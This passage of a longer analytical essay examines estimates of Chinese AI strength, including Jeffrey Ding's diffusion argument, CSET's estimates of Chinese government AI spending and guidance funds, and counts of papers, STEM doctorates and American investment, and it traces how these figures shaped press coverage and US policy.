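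Roy Kamphausen told Ding, "I want to be reassured", but wondered whether Ding was arguing one-sidedly for the West. Ding replied that Chinese analysts also tended to play down China's position. Asked in effect to argue against himself, he offered two ways that China might still overtake the United States. A shift to specialized AI chips could let new companies in, and China might spread American inventions through its economy faster than Americans did. Jeffrey Fiedler had the best objection. He reminded the panel that the US government had a poor record of estimating how long China would take to achieve anything, including the modernization of its armed forces. Even an accurate measurement of China's strength in 2019 would not show how fast it would advance.

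A month later, Vanian (2019) gave Fortune's readers a shorter version in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*. Ding repeated his doubts about patents and papers, and added that some Chinese workers who claimed AI expertise had only technical certificates. He also disputed the belief that Chinese people don't care about privacy. He thought they worried a good deal about companies losing their data, even if privacy from the government was another matter. Vanian compared China's database of a billion facial images with the FBI's 640 million, but this adds little to the argument, since Ding had just told the commission that China was ahead in facial recognition.

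### The diffusion argument

In 2019 Ding treated diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, as a possible Chinese advantage. After studying it, he decided it was one of China's main weaknesses. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding summarizes the argument of his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

Ding's argument starts from the idea of a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, which keeps improving, has uses in many industries, and brings its main benefits only when those industries reorganize around it. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners rebuilt them to suit it. Inventing the technology first is therefore less important than getting thousands of ordinary businesses to use it well. According to Ding, the United States overtook Britain between 1870 and 1914 by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across almost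 all of its manufacturing, even though it did not dominate the new electrical and chemical industries.

If he is right, most comparisons of China and the United States count the wrong things, including much of his own 2018 index. Papers, patents, star scientists and startup funding are measures of invention. For diffusion he used other figures:

- In 2018 more than 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing, over double the Chinese rate.
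- A 2020 report found that fewer than a tenth of small and medium-sized Chinese firms had begun using data-based predictions to improve their operations.
- China ranked 83rd in a United Nations agency's index of access to information technology and its use, 67 places behind the United States.
- Researchers from American companies and universities wrote more than twice as many AI papers together as their Chinese counterparts did between 2015 and 2019.

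In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, a June 2023 interview with the magazine Asterisk, Ding explained why he didn't expect AI to spread through China as quickly as mobile payments, which hundreds of millions of people there use. Mobile payments spread quickly because few people already had credit cards and shopkeepers didn't need engineers to accept them. Cloud computing and factory robots need a large supply of competent engineers, and he expected AI to need them too. As a rough measure of that supply, he counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at a top AI conference, and found about 400 in the United States and 100 in China. Censorship was another obstacle, because a chatbot that can discuss anything is a risk for a company that has to answer for its political content.

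This evidence is old. The adoption figures for Chinese firms come from 2020 or earlier, so they describe cloud computing and older software and can only suggest what would happen with AI. Some of the obstacles Ding described have also gone. In 2023 he said that Chinese companies didn't have access to open-source techniques, which help a technology spread, but as of late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. He also described Chinese businesses as slow to adopt industrial robots, but in 2024 China installed more of them than the rest of the world combined. By the official count, more than 500 million people in China were using generative AI by mid-2025.

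The Chinese government now seems to share Ding's emphasis on diffusion, since its AI+ policy opens with adoption targets. Ding had already noticed that this view appealed to Chinese leaders. A government that can build a nationwide high-speed rail network might well push AI into hospitals, schools and state-owned factories faster than the history of cloud computing suggests.

Ding has a reasonable answer to some of this. A target is not the same as adoption, and a chatbot with half a billion users is the kind of consumer product he always thought China could spread. Spreading AI to small manufacturers with old machines and no engineers is harder, and neither the user count nor the robot total is good evidence about those firms, since large factories buy most robots. But the American side of the comparison needs the same scrutiny. Ding cited a 2024 survey in which only 7 percent of Americans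 used ChatGPT every day, and he acknowledged that the implementation gap "is not unique to China". He was probably right that China lagged in spreading business software around 2020. Whether it lags in spreading AI in 2026 is an open question that his older figures can't settle.

Ding's diffusion argument also does less than his index did to calm talk of a race. A reader who accepts it will worry less about the next Chinese model but may start competing over adoption instead. Ding opens his essay by asking who will lead the next industrial revolution.

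### Who paid, and who listened

The donors are connected to this work through GovAI and its parent institute, and no grant for the 2018 report itself is known. Ding thanked Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser for comments on the report. The donors did not fund Ding's Rhodes scholarship. After his doctorate he became a professor at George Washington University, where he wrote his later work on diffusion, so the donors can take less credit for it.

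People in Washington read Ding's work. In 2019 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reported that his newsletter had more than 4,000 subscribers. When he testified again in 2023, the Commission (2023) reported more than 12,000, including leading policymakers, though witnesses' biographies tend to flatter them. The defense outlet C4ISRNET quoted his testimony in *Will China leapfrog the US in AI* (2019), including his line about hype and his sevenfold figure for military patents. Allen (2019), in the CNAS report *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, thanked him and nine others for their translations, which suggests that some of his influence came from the Chinese texts he made available and not from his conclusions.

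A decision that Ding changed is much harder to find. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise it, suggested in its 2021 final report that China was poised to overtake the United States in AI. Ding later pointed out that the commission based this on China's share of highly cited papers and its investment in startups.

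## CSET's 2019 estimate of Chinese government spending on AI research

Ding's 2018 index of AI strength left out government spending. On July 26 of that year, VeraLinn Jamieson, the US Air Force general in charge of intelligence, said that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017. She expected the total to reach at least $70 billion by 2020, which would mean growth of 80 percent a year. According to The Next Web (2018), she contrasted this with American spending of a couple of billion dollars.

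The Air Force never published the method behind these numbers. Jamieson spoke of "total spending" without specifying government money or research, but commentators assumed she meant government spending on research. A year later, two writers in The Hill compared the $70 billion with the $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research in 2020, as if the figures were comparable.

Better-informed people also believed the totals were very high. In the 2019 CNAS report that thanked Ding for his translations, Gregory Allen wrote that Chinese government spending on AI was "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars", and noted that at least two regional governments had each committed 100 billion yuan (about $14.7 billion). The same month, *Chinese Government-backed Investment Funds Aim to Control $1.7 Trillion* (2019), from the Washington think tank ITIF, compared the funds' target to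 a third of all the assets in global private equity.

### The calculation

CSET tested these claims in its first year. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) started from the Chinese Ministry of Finance's accounts for 2018, which reported 832.7 billion yuan ($120.7 billion) of central and local government spending on science and technology. About half of that, 436.7 billion yuan, was for research and development (R&D), made up of 64.9 billion for basic research and 371.8 billion for applied research and experimental development.

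The accounts don't show how much of this went to AI, so Acharya and Arnold chose two funding programs that publish descriptions of their projects, estimated the AI share of each, and assumed the rest of the budget had the same share.

For basic research, CSET used grants from the National Natural Science Foundation, China's largest funder of such work. It searched the titles and abstracts of the foundation's 2018 grants for terms such as "machine learning" and found 1,268 grants worth $118 million, or 3.1 percent of the money. The foundation's own figures for its main grant program gave 1.2 percent for AI alone and 3.2 percent for AI and automation together. CSET settled on an AI share of 1 to 3 percent.

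Spending on applied research was harder to estimate. CSET used the National Key R&D Programs, in which the central government invites bids for specific practical projects, and read 40 calls for proposals covering 594 sub-projects. Under a strict test, a sub-project had to mention AI, intelligent systems or AI methods, and only 22 passed. Under a generous test, words like "smart", "robot" or "autonomous" were enough, and 85 passed.

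The calls did not give a budget for each sub-project, so Acharya and Arnold divided each program's money equally among its sub-projects. This made the AI share 3 percent on the strict test and 13 percent on the generous one. They lowered the 13 percent to 10 percent because many of the projects that only the generous test counted were for robots and smart factories, where most of the money probably went to hardware.

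The defense figure is much rougher. The ministry's detailed budget lines accounted for 523.9 billion of the 832.7 billion yuan, leaving 308.8 billion unexplained. Two scholars, Yutao Sun and Cong Cao, had attributed similar undisclosed spending in 2011 to China's defense agencies and estimated that a little under 60 percent of it was R&D. Acharya and Arnold assumed that all of the unexplained money in 2018 was military, though they thought this highly unlikely, and applied the same 60 percent. They had no evidence on how much of that went to AI, so they guessed 1 to 10 percent, in line with the civilian programs.

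| Type of research | Total, 2018 (billion yuan) | AI share | AI spending (billion yuan) | AI spending (billion dollars) | Authors' certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.65–2 | 0.09–0.29 | Low to moderate |
| Applied and development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11–37 | 1.6–5.4 | Low |
| Defense | up to 185 | 1–10% | 1.8–19 | 0.3–2.7 | Very low |
| All | | | 13.5–57.5 | 2.0–8.4 | Very low |

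The sums are right except in a footnote that splits the unexplained 308.8 billion yuan into 88 billion of central spending and 300 billion of local spending. Those add up to 388 billion, so the local figure should probably be about 220 billion, which doesn't change the estimate. More importantly, the $0.3 billion for defense isn't a true minimum, because it too assumes that all the unexplained money was military.

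Most of the total comes from the applied research line, which depends on how CSET classified a few dozen short project descriptions. CSET acknowledged this uncertainty, reporting only "low to moderate" confidence that the government spent a few billion dollars and asking readers to take only an order of magnitude from its numbers. But it had moderate to high confidence in ruling out the much larger estimates.

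Although China's total public spending on AI research is uncertain, it is reasonable to be fairly sure of an upper limit. China's reported public R&D spending in all fields was about $63 billion in 2018, less than Jamieson's figure of $70 billion for AI alone. Even $20 billion for AI would have been nearly a third of that amount. Acharya and Arnold thought it very unlikely that China was neglecting its other priorities to that extent, or that it was hiding research spending on that scale, since officials were under pressure to report more of it.

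CSET concluded that China's government probably wasn't "dramatically outspending" the American one. The United States planned to spend nearly $1 billion on civilian AI research and $4 billion on military AI research in fiscal 2020, for a total near the middle of CSET's range for China. This slightly favors the United States, because it compares American plans for 2020 with Chinese spending in 2018, and the Pentagon's figure was only about $1.4 billion in fiscal 2019.

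### Why guidance funds shrink

The largest figures cited for Chinese spending came from guidance funds, state-backed investment funds that seek private money to match public seed capital. By the end of 2018 there were more than a thousand of them, with targets totaling over $1.7 trillion. Acharya and Arnold left them out of the estimate because the funds buy shares in companies, which can spend the money on anything, including rent and marketing. Counting that money as research spending would also mean counting American venture capital, and they expected that comparison to favor the United States.

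The targets were also often unrealistic. Hubei province hoped one fund would attract a trillion yuan, about a third of the province's 2016 GDP. Shanghai's AI fund opened in 2019 with a tenth of its planned $15 billion.

Since people kept citing the funds anyway, Acharya and Arnold made a separate estimate of what they might have put into AI businesses in 2018:

1. They found 48 funds that seemed to focus on AI or other advanced technology, with combined targets of $628 billion.
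2. Chinese guidance funds as a whole had raised at most a third of their targets, which left $209 billion.
3. The national chip fund, which was unusually quick, invested about 20 percent of its capital a year. At that pace the 48 funds would have invested about $40 billion in 2018.
4. The civilian research programs spent 3 to 10 percent of their money on AI. If the funds were about twice as focused on it, they put $2 billion to $8 billion into AI companies.

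So $628 billion of announcements led to at most $8 billion of investment in a year, and CSET thought the real figure was probably lower. Some of that investment was not government money, because the $209 billion included money from outside investors.

CSET returned to the subject in *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021), a study based on hundreds of Chinese documents, including audits, interviews and newspaper reports. It counted 1,741 funds in early 2020, which had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, 43 percent of their combined 11 trillion yuan target. Chinese auditors had examined 235 funds in 2016 and found that only 15 percent had raised any outside capital. A 2018 spot check of venture capital funds found that one in six had never made an investment.

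Many regions set up AI funds although they had few AI companies to invest in. Funds meant for startups made almost three-quarters of their investments in companies that were already expanding or mature. Much of the supposedly private money came from other parts of the state. In four Shandong provincial funds, the government and state-owned enterprises supplied 80 percent of the capital.

But Luong and colleagues did not conclude that the funds were a failure, and thought the model "should not be casually dismissed". Some funds had hired professional managers and were raising and investing large sums, and they could give young technology companies the long-term money that private investors often wouldn't. An official who had read only the 2019 memo might have dismissed the model, so CSET's later work weakened its earlier reassurance, and that seems to have been right.

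### A second estimate, and the press

Another Washington group, the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), was working on the same problem under a National Science Foundation contract, with no connection to the effective altruist donors. IDA is a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. In *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures*, Colvin, Babou and colleagues (2019) argued that a Chinese figure is comparable to American federal spending only if it is an annual sum that the central government actually pays out for AI research. Tianjin's $15 billion AI fund, which journalists had compared with the federal AI budget, seemed to meet almost none of these conditions. The team later noticed that the fund was mostly for robotics.

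*A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, IDA, 2020) gives a much lower figure than CSET's: $138 million for civilian AI research in 2018. This is a minimum and covers only three programs: the National Natural Science Foundation, the National Key R&D Programs and a special AI project. The special project accounts for $82 million of the total, and its budget probably covers several years.

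IDA disagreed with CSET about the National Key R&D Programs. A keyword search gave the IDA team 61 projects, but after reading the descriptions they kept only 11, worth 0.7 percent of the money they examined, against CSET's 3 to 13 percent. They used the US government's budget categories, which put robots, smart cities and big data under separate headings. Both definitions are valid, but IDA's is better for comparing the two governments. The United States had requested $654 million in the same narrow category for 2020.

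Putting 0.7 percent into CSET's calculation would reduce the applied research line to about $0.4 billion. The IDA team would have objected to this, because they thought nobody could credibly estimate the national total when the two main programs made up only about 10 percent of China's civilian research budget and the rest was harder to see. Both teams had also looked at programs that they knew funded AI, which could bias the result upward. These are serious objections to CSET's estimate of $2.0–8.4 billion, but they do little to support claims that spending was in the tens of billions. The two efforts weren't fully independent, since Thomas Colvin, who led the IDA work, had commented on drafts of the CSET memo.

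Journalists quickly connected the memo to talk of a race. MIT Technology Review described the $70 billion as a number of mysterious origin that "floats around" Washington and had fed fears that the United States was losing an AI arms race. The article at first overstated what the evidence showed about military spending, and the magazine later corrected it. South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* pointed out that a lower estimate would undercut some arguments for more American spending.

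Some readers dropped the caveats when citing lower figures for Chinese spending, as others had done with higher ones. CCAS's *China-AI*, a note from an Indian think tank, puts China's spending on military AI research at $2.7 billion, which was the top of CSET's range. It also puts civilian spending at $90 million to $2 billion, apparently because it used the range for basic research alone and misread 2 billion yuan as 2 billion dollars.

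The sharpest criticism came from The Next Web's *Why China's 'military AI budget' is irrelevant* (2019), which responded to the coverage as much as to the memo. It argued that all AI is military AI, because software that predicts fashion trends can be adapted to guide missiles. If so, a low figure for China's military AI spending is not reassuring.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who was reassured by the military figure alone, and China's policy of military-civil fusion strengthens it. It doesn't affect the memo's main result, because Acharya and Arnold added civilian and military research together and still got less than $10 billion. The argument also applies to both countries. If all AI research counts as military, so does the research that Google and Amazon fund, and American companies spent far more than Chinese ones. The article was wrong to say CSET had found that China was probably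 outspending the United States on AI research overall. The memo estimated that the two governments spent about the same amount.

There is no clear sign that people in Washington kept quoting the $70 billion figure after 2019. The memo may have helped, but the figure was a forecast for 2020 and would soon have been outdated anyway. The belief that China was outspending the United States on AI was more durable. A month before the memo came out, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had declared that China was investing more in AI than the United States. A finding about research budgets could not settle that claim, since "investing" can mean almost any kind of funding.

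Jamieson's original claim may have been correct. If she was counting everything that Chinese governments and companies spent on systems with some AI in them, such as camera networks, the total could have been far above CSET's estimate. Nobody outside the Air Force can check what she counted. CSET refuted the harmful version of her claim, which commentators had made up.

### The figures in 2025 and 2026

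*How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (China Banking News, 2025) puts the science and technology budget of China's Ministry of Finance at 1.24 trillion yuan for 2025, about 50% more than in 2018. *China now spends 2.8% of its economy on research* (2026) reports that the statistics bureau, which counts somewhat differently, later put actual government spending in this area at 1.32 trillion yuan for the year.

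If the AI share had stayed at Acharya and Arnold's estimate, spending on civilian AI research would have grown with the budget, from $1.7–5.7 billion to roughly $2.5–8.5 billion. The share has almost certainly risen. It was already rising before 2018, by which time the National Natural Science Foundation's spending on AI grants had roughly doubled in four years. If the share has tripled since then, the range would be about $8 billion to $25 billion. The tripling is only an illustration, but it shows why the 2019 memo is not good evidence of Chinese spending today.

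Guidance funds have also come closer to their targets. Leia Wang, a GovAI associate who interviewed Chinese investors, gives the latest totals in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, published in ChinaTalk. Excluding infrastructure funds, the funds had commitments of 6.44 trillion yuan by the end of 2024, or 62 percent of their 10.39 trillion yuan target, though these are only promises to pay.

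She also reports that nearly a quarter of guidance fund capital between 2000 and 2023 went to firms related to AI. That description is loose and may include a lot of chipmaking, but the 20 percent that Acharya and Arnold called a generous assumption now looks less generous. Using a quarter instead would raise their upper figure for the funds to about $10 billion.

Beijing has since created funds specifically for this purpose. It set up a 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) national AI fund in January 2025 and a 100 billion yuan national venture fund within the following year. The officials behind the venture fund hope to attract a trillion yuan from regional governments and private investors, a target similar to those described in the 2021 study.

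Wang agrees with CSET that the system is wasteful. Local officials want results within the three to five years before their next posting, and many new data centers run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity. But she thinks the system works "remarkably" well for building an industry. In her view, overbuilding lowers prices and pushes companies to sell abroad, as happened with electric cars.

The largest recent estimates count buildings and machines as well as research. Bank of America forecast $84 billion to $98 billion of capital spending on AI in China in 2025, with $56 billion of it from government, according to Tech Wire Asia (2025). This forecast doesn't contradict the memo, because it covers a different kind of spending. But the claim that the Chinese government spends tens of billions of dollars a year on AI, which was probably wrong in 2019, is probably right now.

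Comparisons with the United States depend heavily on whether one counts government or private spending. Recorded Future, a security company, judged in 2025 that Chinese government funding for AI likely exceeded US federal and state funding combined, while private investment was far larger in the United States than in China. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, expected 13 listed Chinese companies to spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and estimated China's whole build-out at 15 to 20 percent of the American level, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026).

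Headline totals are still easy to misread. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was preparing a 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) plan for a national network of data centers. Trivium China (2026), a research firm that follows Chinese policy, replied that officials had announced the number 18 months earlier as the total investment they expected over five years. That is about $60 billion a year, while the largest American cloud companies were on course to spend $760 billion in 2026.

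## Counting Chinese papers, doctorates and private investment

Besides studying China's research budget, which measures effort, CSET tried to measure results by counting the country's AI papers and science doctorates and adding up private investment in its AI companies. When this work began, many people thought China published a great deal of AI research but that little of it was important. The consulting firm McKinsey had written in 2017 that China trailed the United States and Britain in fundamental AI research, and the citation figures in Ding's 2019 testimony supported that view.

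### How CSET counts a paper

CSET merges several databases of scholarly work and removes the duplicates. The result now holds over 280 million articles, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*. Someone then has to decide which of them are about AI, and the choice of method changes the answer. Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023), in *Identifying AI Research*, tried four methods on 72 million papers published since 2010:

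- a search for 139 AI terms in English and Chinese
- software that compares each paper with descriptions of academic fields based on Wikipedia
- a classifier, trained on papers that researchers and volunteer editors had already labeled by subject
- a map of papers that cite one another, in which every paper in a cluster counts as AI if most of them do

| Method | AI papers found | With a Chinese institution | With a US institution | Share of top AI conference papers recognized |
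|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search terms | 2.5 million | 44% | 13% | 50% |
| Academic fields | 2.7 million | 41% | 13% | 44% |
| Classifier | 2.7 million | 38% | 14% | 81% |
| Citation clusters | 1.7 million | 35% | 13% | 76% |

Together, the four methods identified five million papers as AI research, but only about 595,000 were identified by all four. The term search, which CSET had used in earlier studies, gave China its largest share and missed half the papers from the leading conferences. Schoeberl and colleagues recommended the classifier for English-language papers. It found 81 percent of the conference papers, though that figure is slightly high because many of them were in its training data. On a separate test, it found 87 percent of the AI papers, and 89 percent of the papers it flagged were about AI.

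CSET assigns each paper to the countries where its authors worked when they wrote it, whatever their nationality. Papers that a Chinese citizen writes at Stanford count toward the American total, and any she writes after moving to Beijing count toward China's. A paper by two authors in the United States and one in China counts as one full paper for each country. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, divides the credit for each paper equally among its authors, so the same paper would add two-thirds to the American total and one-third to the Chinese.

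Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so CSET ranks each paper against others from the same year. It usually calls a paper "highly cited" if it is in the top 10 percent, though some studies use the top 5 percent.

The rule for joint papers matters because American and Chinese researchers write so many together. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* reports that joint papers made up 28 percent of the highly cited American AI papers in 2021 and about 17 percent of the Chinese ones. These are the same papers, so with full credit given to both countries, China's total must have been about 1.6 times the American one. Leaving out the joint papers would raise the ratio to about 1.9.

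### One set of papers, several rankings

CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory offers free public tools for making these comparisons. Its Country Activity Tracker (2022) compares countries' AI papers, patents and private investment. The Research Almanac (2023) covers papers by topic and can show only the most-cited tenth. The Map of Science groups papers into more than 120,000 clusters, and other tools cover patents and the chip supply chain. Licensing rules keep the underlying database private, but the Observatory has published its AI labels for use with OpenAlex, an open catalog of research, so outsiders can check much of the classification. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which has no particular tie to effective altruism, helped fund the classification.

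The Almanac uses Emerging Technology Observatory figures for AI papers published from 2019 to 2024, which show how much a ranking depends on the measure. Each of the two totals in the table is the number of papers multiplied by the average citations per paper.

| Measure | China | United States | China's figure divided by the US figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI papers | 459,932 | 261,681 | 1.76 |
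| Papers in the most-cited 10% | 59,577 | 43,026 | 1.38 |
| Total citations, all papers | 10.3 million | 8.9 million | 1.16 |
| Total citations, most-cited 10% | 6.8 million | 6.6 million | 1.04 |
| Average citations per paper | 22.3 | 33.9 | 0.66 |

A reporter could accurately use this table to write that China leads by 76 percent, that the two countries are almost level, or that American papers are one and a half times as influential. About 13 percent of Chinese papers are in the top tenth, compared with 16 percent of American papers and, by definition, 10 percent of papers worldwide. This is evidence against the old belief that China produces quantity without quality.

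The leading country also varies by topic. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts China slightly ahead in research on self-driving and other autonomous systems, with 19 percent of papers to America's 18 percent. The two countries are level among the most-cited tenth of those papers. In medical uses of AI, the United States leads by 21 percent to 15 percent.

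### The 2022 study of high-impact research

CSET published its main study of the quality of Chinese AI research in January 2022. It found that Chinese researchers produced half as many papers in the world's top 5 percent by citations as American researchers did in 2010, and about as many by 2019. Researchers from the two countries wrote 24 percent of each country's highly cited papers together.

If Chinese researchers mostly cite one another, their large numbers would lift Chinese papers up the rankings. CSET found some evidence that they do. Only 35 percent of the citations to top Chinese papers came from outside China, although the number of foreign citations was rising steadily. American papers had more foreign citations.

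CSET also counted papers at 13 leading AI conferences, where reviewers choose papers without using citations. China's share rose from 13 percent in 2010 to 31 percent in 2019, while the American share fell from 55 to 51 percent. This measure has its own bias, because the conferences work in English and American researchers have long dominated them. But it suggests that parity in citations overstated China's position at the top of the field in 2019, and that the gap was closing by both measures.

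The brief was more useful on each country's strengths. Chinese researchers wrote a disproportionate share of the best work on computer vision, surveillance and industrial uses. American researchers did the same on transformers, the design behind today's chatbots, and on deep reinforcement learning, AI ethics and AI safety. In early 2022, these strengths were a better guide than the totals to which country would produce the first successful chatbots.

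ASPI's ranking was more alarming and got a lot of attention. Fortune (2023) reported in March that ASPI had found China ahead of the United States in most of the critical technologies it tracked, with the US leading in only a few, such as vaccines and quantum computing. The State Department and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group founded by Eric Schmidt, helped fund the project.

CSET repeated part of ASPI's analysis with its own data for 2018 to 2022. ASPI had found that China produced more highly cited research on machine learning than the United States, and that the two countries were about level in natural language processing, which deals with text and speech. CSET found the United States ahead in both fields, though China led in highly cited AI research as a whole. The two groups had used different databases, ways of finding papers and rules for joint work. CSET advised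 people who publish such rankings to explain their methods and avoid sensational claims, but it did not say that ASPI was wrong.

### The doctorate projection

*China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth* (Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues, August 2021) projected that by 2025 Chinese universities would award about 77,000 doctorates a year in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), and American universities about 40,000. Chinese universities had awarded more each year since 2007.

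The projection for China was fairly safe because the students had already enrolled. In recent years, for every 100 people who started a Chinese STEM doctorate, about 93 received one six years later. China admitted 83,134 students in 2019, which gives about 77,000 graduates in 2025. The United States doesn't publish matching figures on new students, so Zwetsloot and colleagues assumed that the number of American graduates would grow by 2.85 percent a year, the rate at which enrollment had been growing.

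The size of the gap depends on what counts as STEM. Without the health sciences, China was projected to produce 59,053 doctorates in 2025 and the United States 35,622. Adding the social sciences, which are more popular in the United States, made the projection 61,326 to 49,538, and the United States was still ahead on that measure in 2019. The brief gives all these figures, but its title and summary lead with the widest definition of STEM, which includes health.

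Zwetsloot and colleagues also reported that China would lead by more than three to one if the count left out foreign students at American universities. The arithmetic is right, but that ratio is a poor guide to the talent each country can use. Foreigners earned about 42 percent of American STEM doctorates, and the brief cites evidence that at least 75 percent of such graduates stayed for ten years or more. Adding that 75 percent to the American count lowers the ratio to a little over two to one.

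Critics of such counts usually say that Chinese degrees are worse. Zwetsloot and colleagues responded that about 45 percent of Chinese doctorates came from the country's 42 most elite universities, and that universities run by the central government accounted for about 65 percent of recent enrollment growth. They had no good evidence on whether employers valued the graduates, since official Chinese employment statistics are often unreliable. Some studies suggested that most Chinese doctorate holders did little or no research at work, but the same was true of more than half of those in the United States.

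Axios' *China's STEM Ph.D. push* (2021) brought the projection to a wider audience, along with the brief's warning that the gap could damage American economic and national security. Two months later, Zwetsloot (2021), the brief's lead author, argued in *Winning the Tech Talent Competition*, written for CSIS, that the United States would not stay ahead without making it easier for scientists and engineers to immigrate. Few people alarmed about China were asking for this, though Schmidt had proposed it in 2017. It depends on foreign students, many of them Chinese, wanting to stay.

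Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who were working at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had left for Chinese companies or universities. However, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since the 2010s.

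The direction of the projection has held up, though the exact numbers are harder to check. ITIF's *America's Innovation Future Is at Risk Without STEM Growth* (2025) used official data from both countries and found the gap in doctorates widening. Voronoi's *China is Now Churning Out More PhD STEM Grads Than the U.S*, a chart based on similar data, gives China more than 50,000 STEM doctorates in 2022, close to the 55,396 CSET projected. But the chart also shows Chinese output more than doubling since 2007, which doesn't fit CSET's figure of 30,340 for 2007. The chart probably counts fewer fields, so the match may be a coincidence.

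### American investors in Chinese AI companies

The United States has its clearest lead in private investment. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024) used the Observatory's data to compare the two countries from 2014 to 2024. American AI companies received $605 billion in 59,534 investments, while Chinese companies received $86 billion in 8,194. The average investment was about $10 million in both countries, so the American lead came from about seven times as many deals.

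The Observatory takes its figures from Crunchbase, a commercial database of company deals, and defines an AI company broadly. It counts only investment in privately held companies, so it leaves out what Google, Alibaba and other listed firms spend on AI. Crunchbase's data on little-known companies also has gaps.

In February 2023 CSET used Crunchbase to study a more sensitive subject, American investment in Chinese AI. *Turn Off the Tap*, CSET's announcement of an event on the findings, noted that some people in Washington already wanted the government to screen such investments. Emily Weinstein, who had worked on the doctorate study, and Ngor Luong, who had led the one on guidance funds, looked at 2,299 investments in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021. They found that 167 American investors took part in 401 of them, or 17 percent. Those deals were worth $40.2 billion, 37 percent of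 all the money that Chinese AI companies raised.

The $40.2 billion is the full value of every deal that included at least one American investor. If one American firm puts $5 million into a $500 million round, the whole $500 million counts. Investors rarely disclose their shares, and Weinstein and Luong said they didn't know how much of the total was American. The figure probably overstates American investment by a large amount, because deals with an American participant averaged $100 million and the others about $37 million.

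Reporters left this point out. KrASIA's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors* reported that Americans had "funneled" over $40 billion into the companies. Fox News also covered the study, in a story that CSET's press page lists as *US Firms Pumping Billions Into China's AI Sector*. Weinstein told KrASIA that Chinese AI companies would find money with or without American investors, who mainly gave them the prestige of a well-known backer.

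Congress took up the study within months. On July 18, 2023, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party wrote to four American venture capital firms. Its letter to GSR Ventures cited CSET's finding that the firm had made at least 33 investments in Chinese AI companies (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2023). The committee also asked how much GSR had invested in each company, a figure that wasn't available from Crunchbase.

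GSR gave a partial answer, saying it had invested a total of $15 million in five companies that the committee had flagged. The House Select Committee on the CCP published its findings on the four firms and Sequoia Capital in *The CCP's Investors* (2024). Together, the five firms had invested more than $1.9 billion in AI companies that the committee linked to the Chinese military, surveillance or human rights abuses. Over half of that was Sequoia's investment in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The committee called its totals a significant understatement because it had examined only five firms and received limited information from them. Even so, the known American investment in these companies is far below $40 billion.

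Weinstein and Luong had recommended caution. They wanted the government to define its goals, run a pilot program to collect data, and block investment in companies already on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. According to Mondaq's *Congress Ramps Up Investigations of US Venture Capital Firms* (2023), they doubted that screening would cripple Chinese AI over the long term. The committee agreed about the blacklist but also wanted restrictions on whole sectors of Chinese technology.

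On August 9, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14105, on American investment in sensitive technologies in "countries of concern". The Treasury Department's rules took effect in January 2025. They ban some investments in Chinese chips, quantum computing and AI, and require investors to report others. In December 2025 Congress put controls on outbound investment into law. The reporting requirement resembles the data collection CSET had proposed, but the campaign for screening was under way before the study came out. CSET therefore probably supplied names and numbers for a decision many officials already favored.

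### What the counts miss in 2026

Paper counts are a weaker measure of the most advanced AI than they were in 2019, because companies now build almost all of it and publish less about how they do it. *Research and Development*, from the 2026 edition of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, attributes more than 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025 to industry, and notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as the size of their training data. CSET's database can't include unpublished research, and its staff can't know how much there is. These omissions probably lower the American score more, since the most secretive leading laboratories are American. Military research is also missing for both countries.

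The database has also lost Chinese material. CSET had deliberately included CNKI, the main Chinese-language journal database, and explained in *Counting AI Research* that its totals could therefore differ from other counts. Chinese policies have since made such data hard to get, and the Emerging Technology Observatory limits the Almanac to papers with an English title or abstract. In the 2023 comparison of methods, between 16 and 26 percent of AI papers had a title or abstract in Chinese, so the current totals could understate China's output considerably. The effect on counts of the most-cited papers should be much smaller, since researchers who want foreign readers publish in English.

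CSET's general answer to these objections is that nobody should use paper counts alone to decide who is ahead. The Almanac's instructions tell users this, and CSET has written that it treats its results as one piece of evidence, not the sole indicator of who is winning an "AI race". News readers rarely see the instructions. In May 2024 the Observatory gave new figures first to Axios. OODA Loop, a security news site, repeated the resulting claim that China led in more than half of AI's "hottest fields", along with the story's references to a global race. CSET knew how such numbers spread and could have offered the top-cited figures as the headline.

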